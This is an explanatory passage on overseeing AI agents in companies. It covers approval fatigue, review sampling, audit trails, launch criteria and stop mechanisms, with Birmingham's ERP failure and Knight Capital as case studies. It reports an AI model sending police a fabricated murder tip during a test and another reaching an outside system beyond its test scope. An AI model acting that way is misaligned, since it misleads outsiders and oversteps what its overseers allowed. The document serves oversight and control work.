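Michigan either let its software accuse people on its own or did not let it accuse them at all. Gartner argues that companies make the same mistake when they treat agents as "either locked down or fully trusted". Gartner instead describes four levels of autonomy, each with its own controls, which become stricter as the agent's powers increase.

| Level | What the agent may do | Controls that Gartner recommends |
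|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read and report | Limited data access, user logins, usage logs and basic testing |
| Advise | Draft or recommend | All of the above, tests for wrong or invented answers, and training in how far to trust them |
| Act with approval | Act once a person approves | Strong security testing, a clear approval process with an audit trail, and a plan for incidents involving agents |
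| Act autonomously | Act alone within set limits | Constant monitoring, enforced limits, fast rollback, an automatic halt when the agent crosses a threshold, and a clear owner |

Gartner claims that a single set of rules for all agents will be too strict for some or too loose for others. If the rules are strict enough for an agent that moves money, a team that wants a tool to summarise documents may wait months for permission or build one in secret. Rules loose enough for the summariser put too few checks on the agent that moves money. Gartner also warns that at the advise level, a person who sees a recommendation first may stop thinking independently.

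This is an analyst's scheme, and Gartner has not published a test of it. The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that companies using the four levels have fewer failures than companies with uniform rules. Gartner's forecast of demotions is not evidence of this either.

Many companies already limit their agents to simple work. In a survey of 500 enterprises by the IT services company Infosys and HfS Research, almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks, and 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026). The answers don't show whether this is sensible caution or the excessive restriction that Gartner describes.

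One agent often does work at several levels. A customer service agent may look up an order, draft a reply and issue a refund within a minute. Assigning the whole agent to "act with approval" would make a person approve every lookup, so it makes more sense to set the level for each kind of action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) supports this approach by treating autonomy as a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of a more capable model, which means a company can still limit what a very capable agent does alone.

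### How carefully people approve

The best recent data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks the user before running commands or changing files. Users accept 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Users who accept 97% of commands may still be reviewing them carefully, because a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

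An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both would have blocked 943. In August 2026 Anthropic made this check the default for new sessions on several plans, in place of manual approval. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own work. A developer whose company depends on a database would probably take more care reading a command to delete it. The experiment is still strong evidence that people can overlook an obvious danger among many routine requests. Anthropic itself recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

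Users pay more attention to some requests than others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans must be about taste or changed requirements, not safety, but a plan at least gives the user enough to evaluate. A company could therefore ask a manager to approve one plan to refund all 300 customers of a cancelled delivery, instead of 300 separate refunds. The software would then have to reject any refund not covered by the plan.

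Many users skip approvals altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening.

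That can work for a developer who sees a bad edit and restores the old file. It works less well for an email or a payment that has already gone out. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a sample of nearly a million by agents using its models. At that rate, an agent taking 10,000 actions a day would take 80 irreversible ones. The estimate is rough, because a model classified the actions and almost half came from software engineering.

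In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked developers how many steps their agents took before a person intervened. Among 60 agents in use or in pilots, 68% took no more than about ten steps, and 47% took fewer than five. Interviews with 20 teams suggested that the short runs were deliberate. Sixteen had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and teams said they limited their agents' freedom to make them more reliable.

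The survey dates from July to October 2025, and many respondents came through the researchers' own networks. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the figures as fixed rates. Practice was already changing. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The number of steps also doesn't measure how closely a person checks the agent's work. An agent that stops after every four steps could be supervised worse than one that stops after 40 if its user clicks "approve" without reading.

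### Reviewing 2,000 refunds

If a shop's agent proposes 2,000 refunds a day and each takes a minute to review, reviewing them all takes about 33 hours, more than four people can do in a full working day. Reviewing only the largest 5%, or 100 refunds, takes an hour and 40 minutes.

Suppose 20 of the daily refunds are harmful, meaning they would go to the wrong person or to someone with no right to the money. Eight are among the largest 100, which average $400, and the other 12 are among the rest, which average $40. Reviewers cost $30 an hour. The table compares attentive reviewers, who catch 90% of harmful refunds, with reviewers who do only as well as Anthropic's testers. Refunds may be easier or harder to judge than computer commands, so the lower rates are only illustrations.

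| What staff review | Share of harmful refunds they notice | Harmful refunds caught | Loss prevented | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 90% | 18 | $3,312 | $1,000 |
| All 2,000 | 17% | 3.4 | $626 | $1,000 |
| All 2,000 | 5% | 1 | $184 | $1,000 |
| Largest 100 | 90% | 7.2 | $2,880 | $50 |
| Largest 100 | 17% | 1.4 | $544 | $50 |

Reviewing all 2,000 refunds catches the largest number of harmful ones when every reviewer stays alert. Once attention drops to 17%, full review costs more than the losses it prevents, and it catches fewer harmful refunds than one alert person checking the largest 100. Even with alert reviewers, checking the other 1,900 costs an extra $950 and prevents only $432 in losses.

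Time spent on review also reduces the labour that the agent saves. If staff used to spend three minutes on each refund, and the agent saves 100 hours a day, reviewing every refund for one minute would use up a third of that saving. But a proper check might also take three minutes, since the reviewer has to open the order and look at the customer's photographs. Reviewing every refund would then use up the entire saving, while reviewing only the largest 100 would take five hours.

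The result depends on the large refunds being riskier. If harmful refunds were spread evenly, only one would be among the largest 100, and the reviewer would miss the other 19. People can also learn where the limit is and stay just below it, so the shop should also check a random sample of the smaller refunds. Checking 50 a day would take 50 minutes and find a harmful one only about every three or four days. Over 20 days, though, the shop would check 1,000 and find five or six, enough to make a rough estimate of the error rate and notice if it rises.

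### Sorting the actions

The owner can start by listing everything the agent can do and asking whether staff could reverse each action, how much it could cost, and whether it could hurt someone outside the company. Harm to outsiders needs to be considered separately from cost because a sum that is small to the company may be large to the other person. Robodebt's demands were small amounts in a national budget, but some people received them at Christmas when they were already struggling financially.

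The owner then chooses how to control the action. A person can approve it in advance or check a sample afterwards. The software can enforce a hard limit that the agent cannot exceed, or the company can prohibit the action. For the refund agent, the list might look like this:

| Action | What could go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | It changes nothing, but could expose data | The agent acts alone, with access only to that customer's orders |
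| Correct a delivery note before dispatch | Staff can change it back | The agent acts alone, and staff check a sample |
| Make a small refund to the original card | The money is hard to recover, but the sum is low | Hard limits on each refund and on the daily total, with a random sample |
| Make one of the largest 5% of refunds | The money is hard to recover and the sum is high | A person approves it first |
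| Send a refund to a different card | It could pay a thief | Prohibited for the agent; staff handle it |
| Accuse a customer of fraud | It could harm an innocent person | Prohibited for the agent; a person investigates and decides |

Hard limits save the most attention because nobody has to remember to apply them. The software can automatically reject any refund larger than the price paid, or a second refund for the same item. The total also needs a limit, because an agent can do a lot of damage through actions that are each too small to need approval. The shop's smaller refunds normally add up to $76,000 a day, so a daily cap of $90,000 would leave room for a busy day and stop the agent if it began paying people twice.

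The owner must also decide what happens when nobody answers. In both Robodebt and MiDAS, a person's silence led to a finding against them. If an approval request expires, the agent should not take the action, and it should not treat a customer's failure to reply as agreement. If waiting could cause harm, such as by delaying a payment that someone needs for rent, the request should go to another named person before it expires.

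Some sorting can happen while the agent runs. In at least two of the deployments that Pan and colleagues studied, a second model scored its confidence in each answer. Staff received the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without the sample, nobody would see the wrong answers that the model had scored with high confidence.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A refund agent might send its reviewer this summary: "Lamp arrived broken, customer entitled to $400 under the returns policy." The summary would be just as convincing if the agent had opened the wrong order. The reviewer needs to see the order, the price paid, the delivery record, the customer's photograph and any earlier refunds, and the software should fetch these directly from the shop's systems. The screen should also show exactly what approval will do, including the amount and the last digits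 of the card. Anthropic applies the same principle to its automated check, which judges the agent's actions rather than its description of them.

The experience of Michigan's investigators shows why the source of the evidence matters. An investigator who saw only an average of $200 a week could not tell that the claimant had earned all the money in January. A weekly pay record from the employer would have settled the question, but the agency found that employers were often slow to provide one. If the evidence is missing, the reviewer should be able to leave the case undecided without having to justify the delay.

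Reviewers also need to know how the system tends to fail. Michigan now uses AI in processing applications for food assistance. An expert quoted in Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) warned that reviewers who do not understand the AI's limits may defer to it too much. A reviewer for the refund agent would probably learn more from spending half an hour on 20 of the agent's past mistakes than from a general warning to be careful.

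### Signs that approval has stopped working

Near-total acceptance is the easiest sign of inattentive review to measure, but it can also mean that the agent is good. The shop can tell the difference by copying Anthropic's experiment. Each week, someone adds a few fake, plainly wrong refunds to the queue and blocks them from being paid. If reviewers approve most of them, a 99% acceptance rate is not evidence that the agent is good. Reviewers should know that the shop runs these tests, and if they do poorly, the shop should shorten the queue before it reprimands anyone.

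Decision times can also suggest whether reviewers are checking what they approve. Someone who approves 400 refunds in an hour spends an average of nine seconds on each, which is too little time to open an order and examine a photograph. The software can record how long each decision took and whether the reviewer opened the evidence. A minimum waiting time would be easy to add, but it would not make anyone read the evidence, and it would delay reviewers who recognise a simple case at once.

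Reviewers often start approving carelessly after their queue has started to grow. Four people who each work eight hours and spend one minute per refund can review 1,920 refunds a day. If 2,000 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 80 a day and reaches 1,600 after 20 working days. By then customers are complaining, and the quickest way to clear the queue is to select everything and click "approve".

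Staff may also bypass the approval step, as Claude Code users do when they start a session with the checks turned off. Kiro's changes at Amazon reportedly skipped the usual second approval too. The owner should compare the number of completed actions with the number of recorded approvals. If the agent made 130 large refunds last week and reviewers approved 90, then 40 went through without approval.

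When these signs appear, the owner can remove approvals that rarely catch anything, replace some with hard limits, or add reviewers. If none of that is possible, the agent should propose only as many refunds as people have time to check.

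## Launching with tests passed and records working

Someone has to decide that the system is ready for real work before any payment or refund reaches an approval queue, and be able to find out what it did after launch. Birmingham City Council got both wrong when it replaced its finance system in 2022, and it took more than four years to get a rebuilt version running.

### Birmingham's first launch

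Birmingham had run its finances, purchasing and payroll on an SAP ERP system since 1999, and had customised it over the years to suit its own procedures. In July 2019 it announced a move to Oracle Fusion, a cloud-based ERP package, with a budget of about £19 million for the first phase. The council planned to use the new software unmodified and change its procedures to fit, but it customised the software instead.

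Its worst problem was bank reconciliation, the comparison of an organisation's books with its bank statements. If a resident pays £1,500 in council tax, the reconciliation system matches the payment on the council's bank statement to that resident's bill. Without the match, the council has the money but does not know who paid it. Computer Weekly's *How poor IT project management failed Birmingham Oracle implementation* describes a 2019 presentation that warned the council of this problem three years before launch. Oracle's standard tool could not handle bank files that mixed payments from debtors with other payments. The presentation suggested either a lot of manual work or an add-on from Evosys, the firm setting up the software. The council launched with a custom-built tool, which did not work.

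The system went live in April 2022, a year late. Grant Thornton, the council's external auditor, later investigated, and Birmingham City Council's *Notice of Public Interest Report* (2025) announced the auditor's report on 20 February 2025. Computer Weekly's *Why did IT suppliers allow Birmingham City Council to go live* (2025) reports that Mark Stocks, who led the audit, told councillors that "nobody took ownership" and that the information needed to stop the launch had been available. Officers had written that they were struggling with bank reconciliation. The team had reported that parts of the general ledger, the council's main accounts, could not be tested, and it was still receiving change requests. Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026) reports that the council froze the design only two weeks before launch and that the steering committee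 approved the launch without assessing the test results.

Stocks's colleague Thomas Foster said that the council's team had completed tests in many areas and had treated payroll as a priority. Other key areas ranked lower on its list of risks and did not get the attention they deserved. Novaknown reports that the team had done no testing of the main accounts, the bills the council pays, the money it is owed, or bank reconciliation. Ranking risks is sensible when time is short, but the council needed all four to run its finances, so testing them should not have been optional.

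All the suppliers advised the council to go live, but with caveats that Stocks said the council should have examined. According to Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live*, the auditors also found that supplier staff and senior officers had reasons to avoid further delay, including their own reputations. In October 2022 the council signed completion certificates even though many faults remained, and Evosys later pointed to them in answer to the council's complaints.

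Councillors might have delayed the launch if they had understood the risks. But progress reports put the optimistic messages first and left the problems to the detail. Local Government Lawyer reports that officers knew about the faults throughout 2022, yet the auditors could not find a report to the cabinet or another committee up to March 2023 that clearly described them. When one councillor asked the right questions, senior officers replied, in a colleague's words, "Nothing to see here" (Computer Weekly's *Who takes responsibility?*).

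The launch quickly caused harm. An insider told Computer Weekly that the council was holding back thousands of payments to suppliers and could not collect money by direct debit. Data Center Dynamics cites a November 2022 BirminghamLive report that several disabled people had fallen into debt because their payments had not arrived. By April 2024 staff were allocating payments by hand at a reported cost of £250,000 a month.

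Novaknown also reports, without naming a source, that the council's audit trails for detecting fraud were off for more than 18 months. The auditors did find that the council was exposed to fraud, but Computing says this was because the council could not reliably account for its income and spending. If the 18-month figure is right, an investigator today could not use those audit trails to find out who changed a supplier's bank details during that time, even if the payment itself was still in the accounts.

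In September 2023 the council effectively declared itself bankrupt. The auditors called the Oracle system a "contributory factor" in the council's financial position but not a fundamental one, according to Computer Weekly's *Auditor*.

### Whether a better test would have saved the system

According to Say's *Auditor's report highlights failings in Birmingham City Council ERP programme*, the auditors concluded that the faults were so fundamental that the council would probably still have had to start again even if councillors had challenged officers. The council abandoned the first version of its ERP system because it was poorly designed, and testing would not have changed that.

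A failed test could still have prevented most of the damage, because the council would have stayed on SAP while it rebuilt the new system. The old system cost £5.1 million a year to run, and SAP had extended its support to 2027. Waiting would have meant paying the project team for longer and admitting another delay, but the council would still have had working accounts, and residents would not have been the first to find the faults.

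Grant Thornton had its own reputation to consider. It was the council's auditor in March 2023, when it reported that Oracle was not a significant risk, and councillors have asked whether it could have done more. It replied that auditors are not responsible for installing financial systems. Grant Thornton (2024) had also objected to a study of the bankruptcy by two Sheffield academics, Brackley and Leaver (2024), in *Value for money and accountability*, calling their account of its role inaccurate and misleading. Its findings about the launch are better supported than its defence of itself, because the council said it would take on board all of them even though they reflected badly on it.

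### What Birmingham paid and what it has now

Published totals for the Oracle project run from £19 million to more than £200 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| £19.965 million | The budget in the 2019 business case, which included schools |
| £38–40 million | The budget after the first launch slipped |
| £128.1 million | The cost of both installations, as reported to councillors in November 2026 |
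| £131 million | The budget once the council had decided to start again |
| £144.4 million | A January 2026 forecast of the whole programme's cost up to 2027/28 |
| £157 million | The most the council set aside |
| £216.5 million | An estimate by the University of Sheffield's Audit Reform Lab of the damage by April 2026, including lost savings and weaker tax collection |

The best figure for what the council has paid for the software so far is £128.1 million. That is 6.4 times the original budget, and it understates the overrun because the rebuilt system leaves out schools. The £216.5 million figure better measures the harm, but it depends on what the council would have saved and collected with a working system, which nobody can observe.

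Computing wrote in February 2025 that the system had "already cost" £171 million. The council reported a lower total 21 months later, so that figure must either include more than installation or be wrong. Sources also disagree about what the auditors' estimate of £90 million measures. Computer Weekly describes it as the minimum excess over the original budget, which implies a total of at least £109 million. Say describes it as an additional cost after spending had already risen to £38 million, which implies a total of £128 million.

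The council prepared its second launch more carefully. In January 2026 it planned to go live in July, with a possible delay to September, according to Computer Weekly's *Birmingham Oracle project*. The programme director, Philip Macpherson, said the team had set thresholds for defects. Foster told councillors that lowering governance standards would be riskier than another delay. He also found that the process for preparing the finance data for the move was not well established. This mattered because the government's commissioners at the council had said that even a well-designed system would fail if staff loaded it with missing, inaccurate or duplicated data.

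The rebuilt system went live in August 2026. Macpherson's papers for the November audit committee reported no "showstopper" faults, according to Novaknown. That is encouraging, but it is the programme's own assessment after about three months. The first version's failure was clearest when staff tried to prepare the year-end accounts, and the new system has not yet been through a year-end.

### How long a mistake can go unnoticed

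Birmingham's staff noticed their system's faults at once, because suppliers and residents complained. An agent's mistake may not produce a complaint.

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test at Anthropic, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

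Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September. The police system had treated the tip as spam, so no detective had followed it up, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among several kinds of unintended behaviour. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal effect on the outside world. No customer had deployed the agent. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that models also filed visa forms during tests. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

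Another incident took longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside company's system during a security test, because a configuration error had connected the test to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered this only in August. Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts, the full records of what its models did, but had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. If a person had spent one minute on each, the review would have taken about 77 years of full-time work.

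In both cases Anthropic had a record of the mistake all along but lacked a search that would find it soon after it happened. A company with one invoice agent has far fewer records to search, but it can take just as long to find a mistake if it checks too few of them. If one action in 100 is wrong and someone checks ten random actions a week, the first mistake will turn up after ten weeks on average, which is close to the delay in Philadelphia. Checking 50 a week reduces the average to two weeks.

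### What an agent's audit trail must hold

Suppose an invoice agent prepares an £8,000 payment for forty desks that the company has already paid for, and a manager approves it. An ordinary finance log might record only that invoice-agent-01 created the payment on 3 March. An investigator needs much more information than that to find the cause.

| What to record | In this case | What it helps to establish |
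|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A clerk asked for payments on all valid March invoices | Whether a person asked for the payment |
| Model and prompt version | The exact release of the model, and version 14 of the company's standing instructions | Whether a recent change introduced the fault |
| Data read | The invoice and purchase order, but not the payment history | What the agent had to go on |
| Tool calls with arguments | "Create payment", with the supplier number, amount and bank account | What the agent asked the finance system to do |
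| Authority used | The agent's own account, acting for the clerk | Which permission allowed it |
| Approvals | The manager approved after six seconds without opening the invoice | Whether anyone checked |
| Outcome | The bank sent £8,000 on Friday | Whether money left the company |

In this example, the third row points to a likely cause. The agent never opened the payment history, so it could not have known about the first payment. The company can make the software check for earlier payments before accepting a new one, and it should also ask why the manager took six seconds. If the company had kept only the ordinary log, it might have blamed the model and bought a more expensive one, which would have made the same mistake if it also didn't open the history.

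The software that carries out the tool calls should write the record, because an agent that keeps its own log may leave out a step or describe it wrongly. The agent's account must not have permission to edit or delete entries. The log should include refused and failed calls too, since an agent that tries 15 times to open the payroll file has a problem even if it never succeeds. If one agent hands work to another, the entries for both should carry the same reference number so an investigator can follow one invoice through both logs.

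Asking the agent what happened, as the founder of PocketOS did, cannot replace this work. The model writes its answer afterwards to fit the conversation so far, so the answer, like that agent's "confession", is not a record of the cause. The question can also shape the answer. If asked "Why did you ignore the payment history?", the agent may apologise even if it never had access to that history.

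Such an explanation can still suggest what to test. If the agent says it did not see the earlier payment, the investigator can run the same invoice 20 times with the payment history and 20 times without it. If the duplicate payment appears in 18 runs without the history and in none with it, the missing history is very probably the cause. The company can run this test only if it kept the original instruction, the data and the version numbers. Some models write out their reasoning before they act. That text is worth keeping because it predates the mistake, although it may leave out something that influenced the action.

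### How much to keep

Text is cheap to store. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and each action produces 200 kilobytes of text, the records add up to about 730 gigabytes a year. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a year's records would cost about $15 a month. Video of the agents' screens could cost hundreds of times as much, and it is harder to search. For most office work, the text and a copy of each document will be enough.

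Privacy is the stronger objection to logging everything. An invoice agent's full log contains suppliers' bank details, and a payroll agent's contains salaries and sick leave. The log is a second copy of the company's sensitive data, often open to IT staff who can't see the original. If the log leaked, it would do the same harm as a leak by the agent itself.

A log can store an invoice's number and a digital fingerprint instead of a full copy. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it would change if anyone altered the file. An investigator can then open the original and use the code to check that it is the same file. This fails if someone has since corrected or deleted the original, so the log should hold its own copy of the few details that decide a payment, such as the amount and the account number, but it can leave out the rest of the supplier's file.

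The company must also choose how long to keep the records. It might keep the list of actions, times and approvals for several years, and the sensitive contents for one year unless an investigation needs them longer. A 30-day limit would have destroyed the evidence of the Philadelphia tip before anyone looked for it. Even six months, the minimum the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk uses, would have been too short for the incident Anthropic found in August. Keeping less is reasonable for an agent that only summarises public documents. For an agent that moves money, the company should be slow to delete anything, since some companies in the Sinch survey had withdrawn agents they could not audit.

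### Writing the launch conditions before the date

Once a company has announced a launch date, every failed test looks like an obstacle to it. The people who run the project will be tempted to decide that the test was too strict or that staff can work around the fault for a few weeks. The owner should therefore write the launch conditions first, and the finance director should agree to them before anyone proposes a date. For the invoice agent, they might be:

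| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent reads amounts correctly | No errors in 300 varied invoices that the team did not use to build or adjust it |
| It holds invoices that it should not pay | It catches all 50 planted duplicates, credit notes and missing orders |
| The accounts agree with the bank | A full month's payments match the bank statement to the penny |
| The records work | Someone outside the team can reconstruct a planted failure within two hours |
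| No serious fault remains open | The fault list has no entry that could misdirect money, and a named person has accepted each of the others |

An untested condition counts as a failed one. Birmingham's team could not test parts of its general ledger, and that should have stopped the launch just as a failed test would. Any supplier caveat should also go on the list, either as a condition or as a risk that a named person accepts. The finance director should see the actual test results, not only a summary, because Birmingham's summaries left out the bad news. The company should not sign a supplier's completion certificate until the conditions covering that supplier's work have passed.

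Strict conditions can also keep a useful system out of service, and EY found that heavy approval procedures can end small automation projects. A team that wants an agent to sort incoming emails does not need to meet every condition on this list. The finance director should be able to change a condition that turns out to be badly chosen, but should do so in writing and give a reason that would have made sense before anyone saw the result.

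### Running the agent beside the staff

The agent should next work on real invoices without being able to act on them. Staff process each invoice as usual, and the agent gets a copy and records what it would have done. Its account is read-only, so the worst it can do is leak information. Staff should not see the agent's answer until they have finished the invoice, or they may start copying it.

A third person then looks at each invoice on which the agent and the staff disagree. If they disagree on 5% of 800 invoices a month, that is 40 to review. Staff will be wrong in some of these cases, so the review also corrects their mistakes. The third person should also check a sample of the invoices on which they agree, because both might have misread the same blurred number.

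The trial should cover at least one month-end, since that is when an accounts team compares its books with its bank statements and deals with any mismatches. If the agent will help with the annual accounts, the team can run it on last year's records instead of waiting for the next year-end.

During the trial, the company pays for both the agent and the staff. The trial also cannot show how the agent would respond to the results of its own actions. If the agent decides to write to a supplier about two missing desks, the letter isn't sent, so nobody learns how the agent would have handled the reply. When the trial ends, the agent can therefore start with a person approving each action and do more alone as its record builds up.

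### Rehearsing a failure

A company may not notice gaps in its records until someone tries to use them. To check for gaps, the owner can have a colleague plant a mistake in the test copy of the finance system, for example by changing a supplier's bank details so that the agent prepares a payment to the wrong account. The colleague then asks someone outside the team, perhaps an internal auditor, to work out what happened. The auditor gets the date of the payment and ordinary access to the records, but no help from the developers.

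Within two hours, the auditor should be able to say what the agent was asked to do, which version was running, where it got the account number, who approved the payment and which other payments used the same number. The last answer matters most in a real incident, because the company needs to know whether it made one wrong payment or 60.

The auditor has to come from outside the team because developers can often fill gaps in the records from memory, and they may have left the company by the time of a real failure. If the auditor has to ask the developers which prompt was in use that day, the log is missing an entry. The auditor may not even be able to open the log, as the staff in charge of GSA's bots found. If Novaknown's account is correct, a rehearsal in the first week would have shown that Birmingham's audit trails were off. The owner should repeat the rehearsal after any change to the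 logging, and about once a year otherwise.

### How many clean trials are enough

An agent that has processed 300 invoices without an error may still make errors. If it got one invoice in 100 wrong, the chance of it getting 300 in a row right would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. With a higher error rate, the chance would be even lower.

Statisticians express this by saying that 300 clean trials give an upper limit of about 1% at 95% confidence. To find the limit for any number of clean trials n, one looks for the error rate p at which a clean run would have a 5% chance:

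(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small error rates, the answer is close to 3 divided by n. The company can also start with the error rate it could live with and work out how many clean trials it needs:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 800 invoices a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | One working day |
| 5% | 59 | Two working days |
| 1% | 299 | About eight working days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Nearly four months |

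An upper limit of 1% still allows up to eight wrong invoices a month at this company. That may be fine if a clerk checks the amounts before payment, but it is far too many if the agent pays on its own and each mistake costs thousands of pounds. Most companies can't run enough trials to rule out very rare mistakes, so they will need permissions and hard limits to guard against them.

If the agent gets one of the 300 trials wrong, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and the company would need roughly 475 trials with no more than one error to get back to 1%. The team must count the error even if it has since fixed the cause, because developers who drop each failure once they repair it will always end up with a perfect score.

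The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the agent's real work and are independent of one another. If 280 of the 300 invoices come from one supplier that uses a tidy printed form, the company has learned a lot about that form and little about handwritten ones. A clean result applies only to what the trial tested. Birmingham could have run payroll perfectly 10,000 times without learning whether it could match a tax payment to a bill.

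### Testing again after a change

The formula works only if the error rate stays the same throughout the trials. A new model has its own error rate, so the company cannot simply add the old model's successes to the new model's count. If the company changes the model after 300 clean invoices and the new one gets its first 40 right, the limit is about 7%, based on 40 clean trials, rather than 0.9%, based on 340.

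This strictness makes sense even when the new model is better at almost everything and the earlier trials give some reason for optimism, because a model that makes fewer mistakes overall can still make new ones where nobody is looking. Suppose the old model misread ten of every 1,000 invoices, all of them handwritten, so staff learned to check the handwritten ones. If the new model misreads only five of every 1,000, but all of them are printed, the agent makes half as many errors and staff who still check only handwritten invoices catch none of them.

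Changes to the prompt, the tools or the data can have similar effects. In New York's MyCity chatbot, writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change an answer, so a new sentence in an agent's standing instructions might change one too. An update to the finance system may change what a field means. The data can change without anyone at the company deciding to change it, for instance when a large supplier redesigns its invoices. The owner should keep a list of the versions and data sources that the company has tested, and compare it each week with what the agent is using. Where the vendor allows it, the company should fix the exact version of the model so that it isn't updated without notice.

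Checking 300 invoices by hand takes 15 hours at three minutes each, so repeating the whole trial after every small edit would be wasteful. The company can do most of this work just once by saving invoices with their correct answers and having software run them again overnight. It should hide some of these from the developers, who may otherwise adjust the agent until it passes the saved cases without getting better at new ones. After a small change to the prompt, an overnight run with no errors and a few days of closer checking may be enough. A new model should go back to working beside the staff, with the count reset to zero, until it has met the original launch conditions.

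## Stopping, reversing and retiring the system

Trials cannot rule out rare mistakes, so the owner also needs a way to stop an agent that is already working, repair what it has done and get the work done without it. The American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012, when its trading software went wrong and staff had no procedure for halting it. That software was in live use, not part of a cancelled project, and it followed fixed rules.

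### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, explains what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings and paid $12 million to settle the case. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a rule on market access.

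Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. If anything activated Power Peg after that, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order had been filled.

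In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, or on/off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

An internal system began emailing staff at about 8:01 a.m., sending 97 messages that contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

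Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where it came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the router. The monitoring tool did not display limits or send alerts, and it fell behind on busy mornings. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell, an average of about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes. At that rate, an automatic halt at $2 million would have stopped the router almost at once, and one set 100 times higher would have stopped it in under two minutes.

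Instead, Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Going back to an earlier version is often a sensible response to a bad update, but here it made matters worse because the earlier version contained the fault. Power Peg was still on those servers too, and incoming orders now activated it there.

Knight's loss of $460 million in 45 minutes averaged about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The first five minutes may have cost less than that, because more servers began running Power Peg partway through. The final loss also depended on the prices Knight got when it disposed of the shares.

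Knight had a reason to hesitate, since the router carried about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares and halting it would have let customers down. But the firm already shut down some trading strategies automatically when they exceeded their limits, so it knew how to build such a control. The missing stop made the loss much larger but did not cause the fault. According to the SEC, a second person checking the update could have prevented the event.

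### Four things people call a stop

"We can stop it" may mean four different things. Suppose an invoice agent has sent 12 of the 30 payments in a batch, and another 200 invoices are waiting.

| Kind of stop | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new tasks | The 200 waiting invoices stay in the queue | The agent still sends the other 18 payments |
| Interrupt running tasks | The agent halts partway through the batch | The accounts may not show the last payment it sent |
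| Revoke credentials | The finance system rejects anything more from the agent | The bank still processes payments it has already accepted |
| Undo effects | Staff cancel or recover wrong payments and correct the records | Some effects are beyond anyone's power to reverse |

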